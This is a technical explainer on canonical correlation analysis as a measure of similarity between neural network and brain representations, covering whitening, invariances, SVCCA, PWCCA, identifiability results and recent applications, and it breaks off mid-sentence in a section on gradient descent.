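# Canonical correlation analysis as a measure of similarity between neural representations: added dimensions, the cost of whitening, and uses in networks and brains

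## What canonical correlation analysis computes

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that measures how much two sets of variables have in common when both describe the same cases. It forms a weighted sum of the variables in each set and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use it to compare neural activity, with images, sentences or other inputs as the cases. One set of variables is the activity of the neurons in one network, and the other is the activity of a second network, or of a brain, given the same inputs.

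The statistician and economist Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis in 1936. He wanted to know what two groups of variables shared, which comparing one variable with one other could not show. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes two of his data sets. One held schoolchildren's scores for speed and power in both reading and arithmetic, and the other held the prices and quantities of wheat, potatoes, rye and barley. Hotelling concluded from the school data that reading and arithmetic involve one common mental factor. Economists, doctors and meteorologists took up the method, but engineers were slower to do so, and in 2001 a tutorial by Borga still called it "surprisingly unknown in the fields of learning and signal processing". According to Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational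 similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, researchers had used it to compare modelled with measured brain activity before Raghu and colleagues applied it to the layers of artificial networks in 2017.

### Why neurons do not pair off

The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we shuffle the neurons and shuffle their outgoing weights in the same way, the network computes exactly what it did before, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues point out in *Convergent Learning* (2015). So we can't compare two networks by correlating the first neuron of one with the first neuron of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

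A computer can search for the best pairing of units. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, and all four reached an accuracy between 58.65% and 58.84%. When the researchers matched each first-layer unit with its best partner in another network, the correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. They attributed the weakest matches to rare features that one network learns and another does not. They then repeated the matching without allowing two units to share a partner. Units that had to take a different partner often matched much less well. The researchers suggested that one network might use six filters to cover the range of human faces where another uses five, which would leave one filter without a counterpart even though both networks represent the same thing.

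Small groups of neurons match between networks little better than single neurons do. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) searched for small sets of neurons in one network that match small sets in another and found very few, whether near the input or near the output.

Studies of language models have found similar results. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on 5 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted the highest it could reach with a randomly mixed version of that copy. They called the neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. After 300,000 training steps, 5.7% of neurons qualified, and 11.3% did with a threshold of 0.4. Silencing the universal neurons disturbed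 the model's predictions more than silencing the others did. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, likewise found that the tuning of single units (which inputs each responds to, and how strongly) matches between networks, and between brains, more than would be expected by chance. Some units therefore correspond across networks, but a comparison based only on them would leave out most of what the networks represent.

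A one-to-one pairing also needs equal numbers of neurons on both sides, and Khosla and Williams note that unequal numbers are much more typical. The number of channels in a brain recording depends on the electrodes or the scanner, and it need not equal the width of a network layer. CCA compares each set of neurons as a whole, so it needs neither a pairing nor equal numbers.

### Representations and whitening

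Here, a representation is a table of numbers with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p neurons or recording channels. The two representations being compared are X, with p₁ columns, and Y, with p₂ columns, labeled so that p₁ ≤ p₂. Row i of X and row i of Y must hold responses to the same input, but the columns don't have to correspond.

In a convolutional network, every unit responds at many positions of an image, so deciding what counts as a row takes some care. Li and colleagues treated each sampled position as a separate example. Morcos and colleagues averaged over positions, which gave one row per image. In their survey of similarity scores, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) also mention flattening the activations, so that each unit at each position becomes a separate column. The same layer can therefore yield a tall,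 narrow table or a short, very wide one.

The first operation on either table is centring: subtract from each column its own mean, so that every column averages zero and differences in baseline activity drop out. For centred columns the covariance matrix is

Σxx = XᵀX / (n − 1).

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σxx holds the variance of each neuron in X, and the entry in row j, column k is the covariance of neurons j and k. Σyy is the corresponding matrix for Y. The cross-covariance matrix Σxy = XᵀY / (n − 1) holds the covariance of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y.

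Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction of a representation has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions correlate. Multiplying X by the matrix Σxx^(−1/2) whitens it. If the n inputs are pictured as a cloud of points, this rotates the cloud until its axes no longer correlate, divides each axis by its standard deviation, and rotates the cloud back, so that an elongated cloud becomes round. Σxx must be invertible, which requires more inputs than neurons and no neuron whose activity is an exact linear combination of the others.

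### What a score can ignore

Two representations can differ in every entry and still be the same for some purpose, so we specify which transformations should not change their similarity score. A score s is invariant to a class of transformations if s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for all representations X and Y and all matrices A and B in that class.

An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or a reflection. It preserves the distance between any two inputs, and renumbering the neurons is one example. An invertible linear transformation is any reversible mix of rotating, stretching and shearing. It can move distant inputs close together or close inputs far apart, but it loses no information, because the inverse matrix recovers the original table. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) says the activation spaces of two networks may differ by an invertible linear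 transformation, and concludes that comparing their coordinates directly is generally not meaningful.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score which ignores both rotation and the rescaling of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear transformation. This is because any invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, then a separate stretch along each axis, then another rotation. The dispute over CCA is whether a similarity score should ignore all invertible linear transformations, as CCA does, or only orthogonal transformations and changes of overall scale, as does linear CKA, a score built from inner products between examples.

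### From correlations to singular values

Take a list of weights w, one for each neuron in X, and a list v, one for each neuron in Y. Then Xw is a column of n numbers, the activity of a composite neuron that mixes the real ones in the proportions w, and Yv is a composite on the other side. CCA looks for the two composites that correlate most strongly. In terms of the covariance matrices their correlation is

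ρ = wᵀ Σxy v / √(wᵀ Σxx w · vᵀ Σyy v).

Doubling w doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so only the proportions of the weights matter. The denominator complicates the problem because it makes the correlation depend on the variances within each representation as well as on the relation between the two.

Whitened coordinates clear it away. Substitute w = Σxx^(−1/2) a and v = Σyy^(−1/2) b. The product wᵀ Σxx w becomes aᵀa, the squared length of a, and the product vᵀ Σyy v becomes bᵀb. If a and b have length 1, the denominator is 1 and what remains is

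ρ = aᵀ M b, where M = Σxx^(−1/2) Σxy Σyy^(−1/2).

M is the cross-covariance matrix of the two whitened representations. The problem is now to find the unit vectors a and b that maximize aᵀMb. They can be found with the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a set of non-negative stretch factors called singular values, and another rotation. The maximum is the largest singular value of M, and the first pair of singular vectors attains it.

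That gives the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between any pair of composites that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and it equals the second singular value of M. Repeating this step gives the rest of the p₁ singular values of M, so the canonical correlations are ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ ρ_p₁, each between 0 and 1. Each composite is uncorrelated with every other composite on either side except its partner.

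Hotelling reached the same numbers by another road. He used Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for maximising one quantity while holding others fixed, and arrived at an eigenvalue problem:

Σxx^(−1) Σxy Σyy^(−1) Σyx w = ρ² w,

where Σyx is the transpose of Σxy. The eigenvalues are the squared canonical correlations. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) credits the solution by singular values to Healy, in 1957. Karakasis and Saad call it the preferred route in practice, because it delivers the correlations themselves instead of their squares.

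The derivation also shows why CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations. Whitening does not have a unique result, because a round cloud stays round when it is rotated. If X is replaced by XA, with A invertible, and then whitened, the new whitened table can differ from the old one only by an orthogonal transformation, because both are round clouds made from the same columns. M therefore changes only by a rotation or reflection on each side, which leaves its singular values unchanged. Because whitening is not unique, *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) presents CCA as a special kind of whitening, the one that lines up the two data sets direction by direction.

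### The same numbers as angles

A second way to describe CCA uses geometry instead of covariance matrices. Each column of X is a list of n numbers, one for each input, and so a point in n-dimensional space. The columns of X span a flat subspace through the origin, which contains every composite neuron that one can build from X, and the columns of Y span another. CCA compares the representations by comparing the orientations of these two subspaces, much as one might measure the angle between two sheets of card.

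If Qx and Qy are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, meaning sets of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span them, then the singular values of QxᵀQy are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other, and each later one is the smallest among lines perpendicular to those already used. One valid choice is Qx = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), with Qy built from Y in the same way, which makes QxᵀQy equal to the matrix M because the factors of n − 1 cancel. A canonical correlation of 1 therefore means an angle of zero, so both representations contain that direction exactly, and a correlation of 0 means a right angle.

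The French mathematician Camille Jordan described these angles in 1875, six decades before Hotelling. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, credits Jordan with the concept and Hotelling with the definition that gives the angles one after another. Karakasis and Saad add that Hotelling's paper already interprets the method geometrically, treating the columns of data as points in n-dimensional space and the canonical correlations as cosines.

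In this picture, the invariance follows directly because mixing the columns of X by an invertible matrix gives new columns that span the same subspace, and the angles depend only on the subspaces. Kornblith and colleagues use this fact to make any score that is invariant only to orthogonal transformations invariant to all invertible linear transformations. They replace X and Y with orthonormal bases Qx and Qy before computing the score.

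### Reducing the list to one number

CCA returns p₁ correlations, and most studies want a single score. The two common summaries are averages over the smaller width:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p₁) / p₁

R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁

Yanai's generalised coefficient of determination is an older name for the second formula, R²_CCA. The sum of squares without the division is Pillai's trace, which several statistics packages routinely print. If we whiten X and predict each of its directions from Y by linear regression, R²_CCA is the average share of variance that the predictions explain.

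Squaring shrinks weak correlations proportionally more than strong ones, so the mean correlation and R²_CCA can rank the same comparisons differently. For example, correlations of 1 and 0 have the same mean as two correlations of 0.5, but R²_CCA is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. Both summaries weight every canonical direction equally, regardless of how much of the original activity lies along it. One variant, SVCCA, drops low-variance directions before running CCA, and another, PWCCA, replaces the plain average with a weighted one.

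Because the measure divides by the smaller width, a score of 1 between representations of different widths means only that a linear map can reconstruct the narrower one exactly from the wider one. The wider one may also contain a lot of information that the narrower one lacks.

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, depends only on the canonical correlations and equals −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²). Neural activity is seldom jointly Gaussian, and CCA detects only linear relations. Karakasis and Saad point out that two data sets can share a nonlinear common variable even when every canonical correlation is below 1. For example, one neuron might respond with a value z and another with z². If z is distributed symmetrically around zero, the two responses are uncorrelated, although z completely determines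 z².

### A worked example with two neurons on each side

Let X and Y have two neurons each, with these covariances:

Σxx = diag(9, 1), Σyy = diag(1, 4), Σxy = diag(2.4, 1).

Here diag(9, 1) is a matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The neurons of X therefore have variances 9 and 1 and are uncorrelated, and the neurons of Y have variances 1 and 4. The first neuron of X covaries only with the first neuron of Y, and the second only with the second neuron of Y.

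Whitening a diagonal matrix is just division by standard deviations, so Σxx^(−1/2) = diag(1/3, 1) and Σyy^(−1/2) = diag(1, 1/2). Multiplying out,

M = diag(2.4 / (3 × 1), 1 / (1 × 2)) = diag(0.8, 0.5).

The canonical correlations are 0.8 and 0.5, which correspond to angles of about 37 and 60 degrees. Mean CCA is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. R²_CCA is (0.64 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.445. If the data were Gaussian, the two representations would share about 0.94 bits of information per input.

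Multiplying the first neuron of X by 10 raises its variance from 9 to 900, its standard deviation from 3 to 30, and its covariance with the first neuron of Y from 2.4 to 24. The first entry of M is still 24 / (30 × 1) = 0.8, so both summaries are unchanged. Without whitening, the relevant values would be the singular values of Σxy, which are 2.4 and 1 before the change and 24 and 1 after it. A score based on raw covariance would then depend almost entirely on one neuron. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives the same reason for whitening first, using an example in which a coordinate is multiplied by a million.

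Rescaling also leaves ordinary correlations between single neurons unchanged, but mixing neurons can change them. Suppose we replace the second neuron of the original X with the sum of its two neurons. The new neuron has variance 10 and correlates with the first neuron of X, so Σxx is no longer diagonal. The second neuron of Y had a correlation of 0.5 with the old second neuron of X, but its highest correlation with any single neuron in the new X is only 1 / (√10 × 2), or about 0.16. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would therefore miss most of the match. CCA still gives 0.8 and 0.5, because its search over weights w includes subtracting the first neuron from the sum, which recovers the old second neuron.

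The rescaling result also holds in full-sized networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares a network with a copy that computes the same function but has each channel multiplied by its own factor. The canonical correlations between the two stayed at 1 up to rounding error, even with dead units in the layer.

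## The case for ignoring every invertible linear change

A layer in the middle of a network affects the output only through the layers that take input from it, and these usually begin by computing weighted sums of its activations. Morcos and colleagues give this as a reason why CCA suits neural networks. If the next layer can form exactly the same weighted sums from two representations, the rest of the network can compute the same output from either. A score that separates the two is therefore measuring a difference that need not affect the output.

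### What the next layer can undo

Let W be the weight matrix of the next layer, which therefore receives XW. Replace X by XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W by A⁻¹W. The next layer now receives

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW,

which is what it received before. The matrix A may stretch one direction a thousandfold and squash another, and the output of the network stays the same. The argument also covers a researcher who reads the layer from outside. Whatever a linear classifier extracts from X with weights w, it can extract from XA with weights A⁻¹w. CCA gives X and XA a score of 1.

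An invertible linear change can alter the angles and distances between inputs without altering a network's predictions. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Jericho Cain inserted an invertible map after a hidden layer of a trained network and put its inverse into the final classifier. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs (the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors) changed by 0.13 on average, and a typical input lost one or two of its ten nearest neighbors. Cain repeated the test on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the map's largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbor, again with identical predictions. A pure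 rotation changed none of the cosines.

The argument establishes that X and XA are equally useful to a linear readout, but not that training would ever produce one network with X and another with XA. Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero. A layer that produces X this way may be unable to produce XA with any choice of its own weights, so Cain had to add the map as an extra step. In networks where many later layers take the same activations as input, each of those layers would also have to apply the inverse.

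### What training leaves undetermined

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would settle its value. The weights of a neural network are not identifiable, since one can renumber the neurons without changing any output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for a large family of models the last hidden representation is identifiable up to an invertible linear transformation. The family contains the models that assign probabilities to outputs by

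p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate outputs y′. Here f(x) is the list of M activations in the last hidden layer for input x, and g(y) is a list of M weights belonging to output y. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The proof is short. Suppose two trained models, one with f and g and the other with f′ and g′, assign the same probabilities to everything. Take two outputs, a and b, and divide the probability of a by the probability of b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

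(g(a) − g(b))ᵀ f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀ f′(x)

for every input x. Now choose M such pairs of outputs and collect the differences as the columns of two square matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x),

and the matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input. The two representations are therefore linear transformations of each other. In the other direction, replacing f by Af and g by (Aᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every probability unchanged, so the training data cannot favor one choice of A over another. CCA ignores exactly the difference that the data leave open.

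Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that L and L′ be invertible the diversity condition. A classifier can meet it only if it has at least M + 1 classes. GPT-2 has more than enough, since it chooses among about 50,000 tokens and its representation has roughly a thousand dimensions. A ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer cannot meet the condition, and many of the best-known experiments with CCA used roughly similar networks.

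The theorem assumes identical output probabilities. Trained networks never quite meet this condition, so Roeder and colleagues used CCA to measure how close they come to the result it predicts. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional representation, mean CCA between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top half of an image with its bottom half. Similarity between separately trained copies rose during training, with more data, and with more hidden units, over a range from 64 to 8,192. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through the four published sizes of GPT-2. The last hidden layers were much more alike across sizes than three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest. However, their proof covers only models of equal width, and the four GPT-2 models differ in width. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues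 (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, credit Marconato and colleagues with an extension to unequal widths.

Nearly identical output probabilities guarantee much less about representations than identical ones do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can come arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, while no linear map comes close to relating their representations. In their construction, each input's activation vector is closest in direction to the weight vector g(y) of its correct label. The second model has the same weight vectors, but they are assigned to different labels, and the clusters of inputs move with them. As all the weight vectors grow longer, both models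 give nearly all the probability to the same answers, so their outputs converge, but their clusters remain arranged differently. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and raised the length of the weight vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, and mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

They found a milder case in practice. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean CCA of only 0.55. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their performance was more similar than their detailed probabilities.

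Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels. If that distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for this bound to be informative. In synthetic tests, though, wider networks were closer to each other under this distance and also had more similar representations.

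CCA can still be the right measure for a last hidden layer. It gave the constructed pairs low scores because they were not linearly related. Given the 2025 result, though, we can no longer expect two networks that perform equally well to be linear copies of each other.

The identifiability argument for ignoring every invertible linear change is strong for the last hidden layer but weaker for earlier ones, where the case has to rest on the argument from the next layer. Nelson and colleagues proved that if training settles a network's outputs, it also nearly settles its intermediate representations, up to rotations, reflections and shifts. If the later layers hardly stretch or shrink distances, then fixed distances between outputs imply nearly fixed distances in the layer that feeds those later layers, and only a rigid motion preserves all distances. The remaining error depends on how much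 the later layers distort distances. Where they distort them little, a score for a hidden layer need not ignore shearing and uneven scaling, because training does not leave those free to vary.

### SVCCA

Whitening gives every direction of a representation the same variance, including directions in which the activity barely varies. If those low-variance directions are noise, they differ between networks, and their low correlations reduce the mean correlation. With few inputs, they can also correlate by chance and raise it. *SVCCA* (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), published by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues in 2017, proposed removing these directions before computing the correlations.

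The procedure begins with the singular value decomposition of each centred representation,

X = U S Vᵀ,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of activity across the inputs, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of S give their sizes. The variance along direction i is proportional to sᵢ². One then keeps the smallest number k of directions for which

(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s_p²) ≥ 0.99,

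and does the same for Y. CCA compares the two reduced representations, and SVCCA is the mean of the resulting canonical correlations:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_r) / r,

where r is the smaller of the two numbers of retained directions. Since CCA whitens whatever it receives, the sizes in S have no further influence once they have decided which directions survive.

Because SVCCA drops low-variance directions, it is not invariant to all invertible linear transformations. Suppose X has two uncorrelated neurons with variances 99.5 and 0.5, and Y has two uncorrelated neurons with variance 1. The first neurons correlate at 0.9, the second neurons at 0.1, and nothing else correlates. SVCCA drops the second neuron of X and returns 0.9. Multiplying that neuron by 10, which the next layer could undo, raises its variance to 50, so SVCCA keeps it and returns 0.5. Plain mean CCA is 0.5 in both cases. SVCCA's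 score is guaranteed to stay the same only under transformations that preserve the retained subspace, such as rotations and changes of overall scale.

Raghu and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in their own results. Batch normalization rescales each neuron separately, so it should leave a CCA score at exactly 1. The SVCCA score between a layer and its batch-normalized version was slightly lower, because the rescaling had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

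Researchers have since computed SVCCA in different ways. Many fix the number of directions instead of the share of variance. Roeder and colleagues, for example, used 16, 64, 256 and 768 directions to compare GPT-2 models. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the mean correlation with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations, which spreads out values close to 1. SVCCA scores from different studies may therefore not be on the same scale.

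### PWCCA

Morcos, Raghu and colleagues kept all the directions but changed how they averaged the correlations. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end were still rising long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and picked the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. The directions that had changed least remained stable for the rest of training. The others quickly lost their correlation with later states, which suggested that the network did not depend on them.

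Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, gives each canonical correlation a weight according to how much of the original activity its direction accounts for. Let hᵢ be the activity of the i-th composite neuron of X across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the activity of the j-th original neuron. The raw weight is

α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|,

the sum over all neurons of the absolute inner product with that composite. Dividing by the total gives weights αᵢ that add up to 1, and

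PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … .

In the earlier example, the two neurons of X had standard deviations 3 and 1, and the canonical correlations were 0.8 and 0.5. The weights from X are 0.75 and 0.25, so PWCCA is 0.725, compared with a mean CCA of 0.65. Multiplying the first neuron by 10 changes the weights to 30/31 and 1/31 and raises the score to 0.79. Taking the weights from Y, whose neurons had standard deviations 1 and 2, gives 0.6. PWCCA therefore depends on the scale of the original neurons and on which representation supplies the weights. A rotation can also change the score, because the formula adds absolute values rather than squares. For example, the raw weight of a direction that lies along one neuron doubles when a rotation spreads it evenly over four.

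To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial representations with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Each pair shared a signal, up to a rotation, in 20 to 199 dimensions, and the remaining dimensions contained weak, independent noise. As the proportion of signal dimensions shrank, the unweighted mean fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed nearly constant. The test favors PWCCA because the noise was deliberately made weaker than the signal. The researchers justify this choice by noting that pruning small weights does little harm to trained networks.

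Papers also differ somewhat in how they compute the weights. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computes them from the sum of each composite neuron's absolute values across the inputs, and attributes this version to the code that Morcos and colleagues released.

According to the argument from the next layer, the size of a direction does not matter, because later weights can amplify it. Both corrections, SVCCA and PWCCA, are in tension with this argument because they use size as a sign of importance. Anyone who adopts either has already accepted part of the opposing view, at least as a practical rule for telling signal from noise.

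### What the experiments of 2017 and 2018 found

Raghu and colleagues first asked how many directions a layer needs. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and used SVCCA to rank the directions the two had in common. Then they restricted a layer's output to the top-ranked directions, without retraining. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. When they kept individual neurons instead, they needed far more to do as well, whether they chose them at random or, in other layers, took the most active ones. The useful directions were also spread across neurons. Keeping 100 well-chosen neurons could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions, so they inferred that each direction involved at least five neurons on average. They used the same idea to compress networks, in one case cutting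 each of several top layers to 0.35 of its original size with hardly any loss of performance.

They next compared every layer at each stage of training with every layer of the finished network. In both a convolutional and a residual network, layers near the input reached their final form before later ones, except for the very top layers. Morcos and colleagues later saw the same order in recurrent networks trained on two collections of English text.

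Part of this pattern could come from the measure. Before its nonlinearity, a first layer computes linear functions of small image patches. If it has more filters than a patch has pixel values, random weights already span every direction that trained weights can, so CCA would give 1 before any training. But Raghu and colleagues also had evidence that does not rely on a similarity score. In freeze training, they stopped updating the layers one by one from the bottom up, each at a time proportional to its depth. This saved computation and, over ten runs, appeared to improve accuracy on test images.

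Another experiment compared the layers of a large image classifier with its output for particular classes. Sensitivity to fire trucks appeared in much earlier layers than sensitivity to dogs, and similar-looking breeds had almost the same sensitivity curve across the layers. A shortcut based on the Fourier transform made the calculation feasible for convolutional layers.

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to test whether networks that generalize resemble each other more than networks that memorize. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. All ten reached almost zero training loss, but the second group could only have memorized the answers. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of networks at each layer as 1 minus PWCCA. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally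 similar. In the later layers, the true-label networks were clearly closer to one another, while the shuffled-label networks were no closer to each other than to the true-label networks. The distances among the true-label networks still stayed well above zero in the late layers.

This comparison illustrates the value of linear invariance. Cosine and Euclidean distance between the activations showed no difference between the groups. Unweighted CCA showed the broad difference, but not that the generalizing networks grew more alike again in the last two layers.

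In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks at each of 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters. Wider networks were more similar to each other, with the average distance falling from about 0.47 to 0.28. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. Distance on the training images correlated with accuracy on test images at −0.96, the most quoted number from this work. Morcos and colleagues suggested that distance might be used to predict test accuracy without setting aside validation data. The correlation supports that idea less than it seems to, because wider networks were both more accurate and more alike. A correlation near −1 would appear across widths even if distance did not predict accuracy among networks of the same width.

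In the last of these experiments, they trained 200 networks of one design with different random starts and learning rates (the size of each training step) and compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters, one far from the other four, and the clusters corresponded to the learning rates. Test accuracy alone would not have shown this grouping, because many of the networks had similar accuracy. An earlier study had sorted the same networks by how well they withstood the deletion of filters, and its groups matched the five clusters almost perfectly. This result has the best independent check of any from these two years, because deleting filters doesn't involve a similarity score.

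### Uses in 2025 and 2026

CCA is best justified when the question is itself about linear maps. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) describes a way to speed up language models by replacing some of their compute-heavy attention layers with linear maps. The canonical correlations between a layer's input and output give an upper bound on the error of the best linear replacement. The method ranks the layers by this bound and replaces those with the highest correlations. The scale of the activations doesn't matter for the ranking, because the replacement map can produce any scale.

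Similar reasoning applies when researchers want to know whether one could translate between two models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports consistently high SVCCA scores, using the top 64 and 128 directions, between independently trained models that turn text into vectors, and takes the scores as evidence that the models are linearly compatible. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies SVCCA to language models of different sizes after processing each with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA to relate the layers of speech models to external properties rather than to another network.

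The full list of canonical correlations can be more informative than their mean. In *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that plan the path of a self-driving car. The planners had the same design, but one took its input from a vision-language model and the other from a vision-only network. Between the two image encoders, 5 of 28 canonical correlations exceeded 0.8. Just before the final output of the trained planners, 28 of 78 did. The mean rose only from 0.61 to 0.63 because the larger set also contained many weak correlations. Linear CKA, which gives more weight to high-variance directions, rose from about 0.22 to 0.54.

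The comparison had a practical purpose because each system did better in some traffic scenes. Always picking the better of the two paths would have raised the score on a driving benchmark from 90.80 to 93.58. Ang and colleagues tried to predict the better system from features of the representations alone and reached only 90.96. Selecting based on the proposed paths themselves raised the score to 92.10. So knowing how much two representations share helped little in deciding which to trust in a given scene.

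In pathology, *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) used a version of CCA for more than two data sets to map several encoders of microscope images into one 64-dimensional space. Chanda and Madiraju then took one encoder's vector for an image patch and searched for the same patch among 5,000 vectors from another encoder. Without alignment, the search succeeded at about the chance rate of once in 5,000 tries. The right patch came first 99.7% of the time after CCA alignment and 60.4% after Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotation and overall scaling after an initial reduction to 64 dimensions. However, Procrustes alignment was better at preserving each patch's original neighbors and reconstructing the original activations. Chanda and Madiraju relied less on CCA when scoring the similarity of whole-slide encoders, because they had few slides compared with the 512 to 1,280 dimensions of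 each encoder.

Image classification offers a more direct test of whether shared directions are the useful ones. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) applied CCA to four trained image encoders of different sizes to find the directions that a larger encoder shared with a smaller one. They trained a linear classifier on only those directions, using a tenth of the training images in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the same number of high-variance directions.

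| Encoder | Partner | Dimensions | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, PCA | Accuracy, CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Tiny | 384 → 192 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Base | Tiny | 768 → 192 | 68.6% | 65.8% | 69.9% |
| Base | Small | 768 → 384 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Large | Tiny | 1,024 → 192 | 79.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| Large | Small | 1,024 → 384 | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| Large | Base | 1,024 → 768 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 80.9% |

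CCA beat PCA in four of the six pairings. It lost when the partner was much smaller than the large encoder. On Caltech-101, a dataset with very uneven class sizes, accuracy for one encoder dropped from 86.29% to 55.22% with CCA. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the common classes dominating the covariance estimates used for whitening. Consistent with this, accuracy declined steadily as they made the training set more uneven.

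The largest gains came from encoders that kept all their dimensions. The tiny encoder went from 34.2% to between 44.7% and 44.8% with each larger partner. The largest gain of all, from 29.0% to 41.6%, came from a tiny encoder without fine-tuning (extra training on the task) whose partner was a fine-tuned encoder of the same size. When the number of dimensions stays the same, the CCA projection is an invertible linear map. It adds no information from the partner, and any linear classifier on the new coordinates has an exact equivalent on the old ones. Whitening is therefore a more likely cause than knowledge passing from the larger model to the smaller one, which is how Lewis and colleagues describe the gains with larger partners. Whitening makes it easier for gradient descent to find a good classifier in a fixed number of steps. Two representations that are identical according to CCA can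 thus differ by ten percentage points or more in how well a classifier trained on them performs in practice.

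## The case for keeping the size of each direction

If whitening a representation changes how well a classifier learns from it, then the variance along each direction affects learning, yet CCA scores do not depend on that variance. Kornblith and colleagues made this objection in 2019, arguing that a similarity score should stay the same under rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but should change when some directions are stretched more than others. They also raised the practical problem that CCA fails when a representation has more neurons than there are inputs, but they called the effect of scale on training the deeper issue.

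### What gradient descent responds to

Gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose we use it to fit a linear readout Xw to some target. If X has variance λ along one of its principal directions, each step multiplies the remaining error along that direction by

1 − ηλ,

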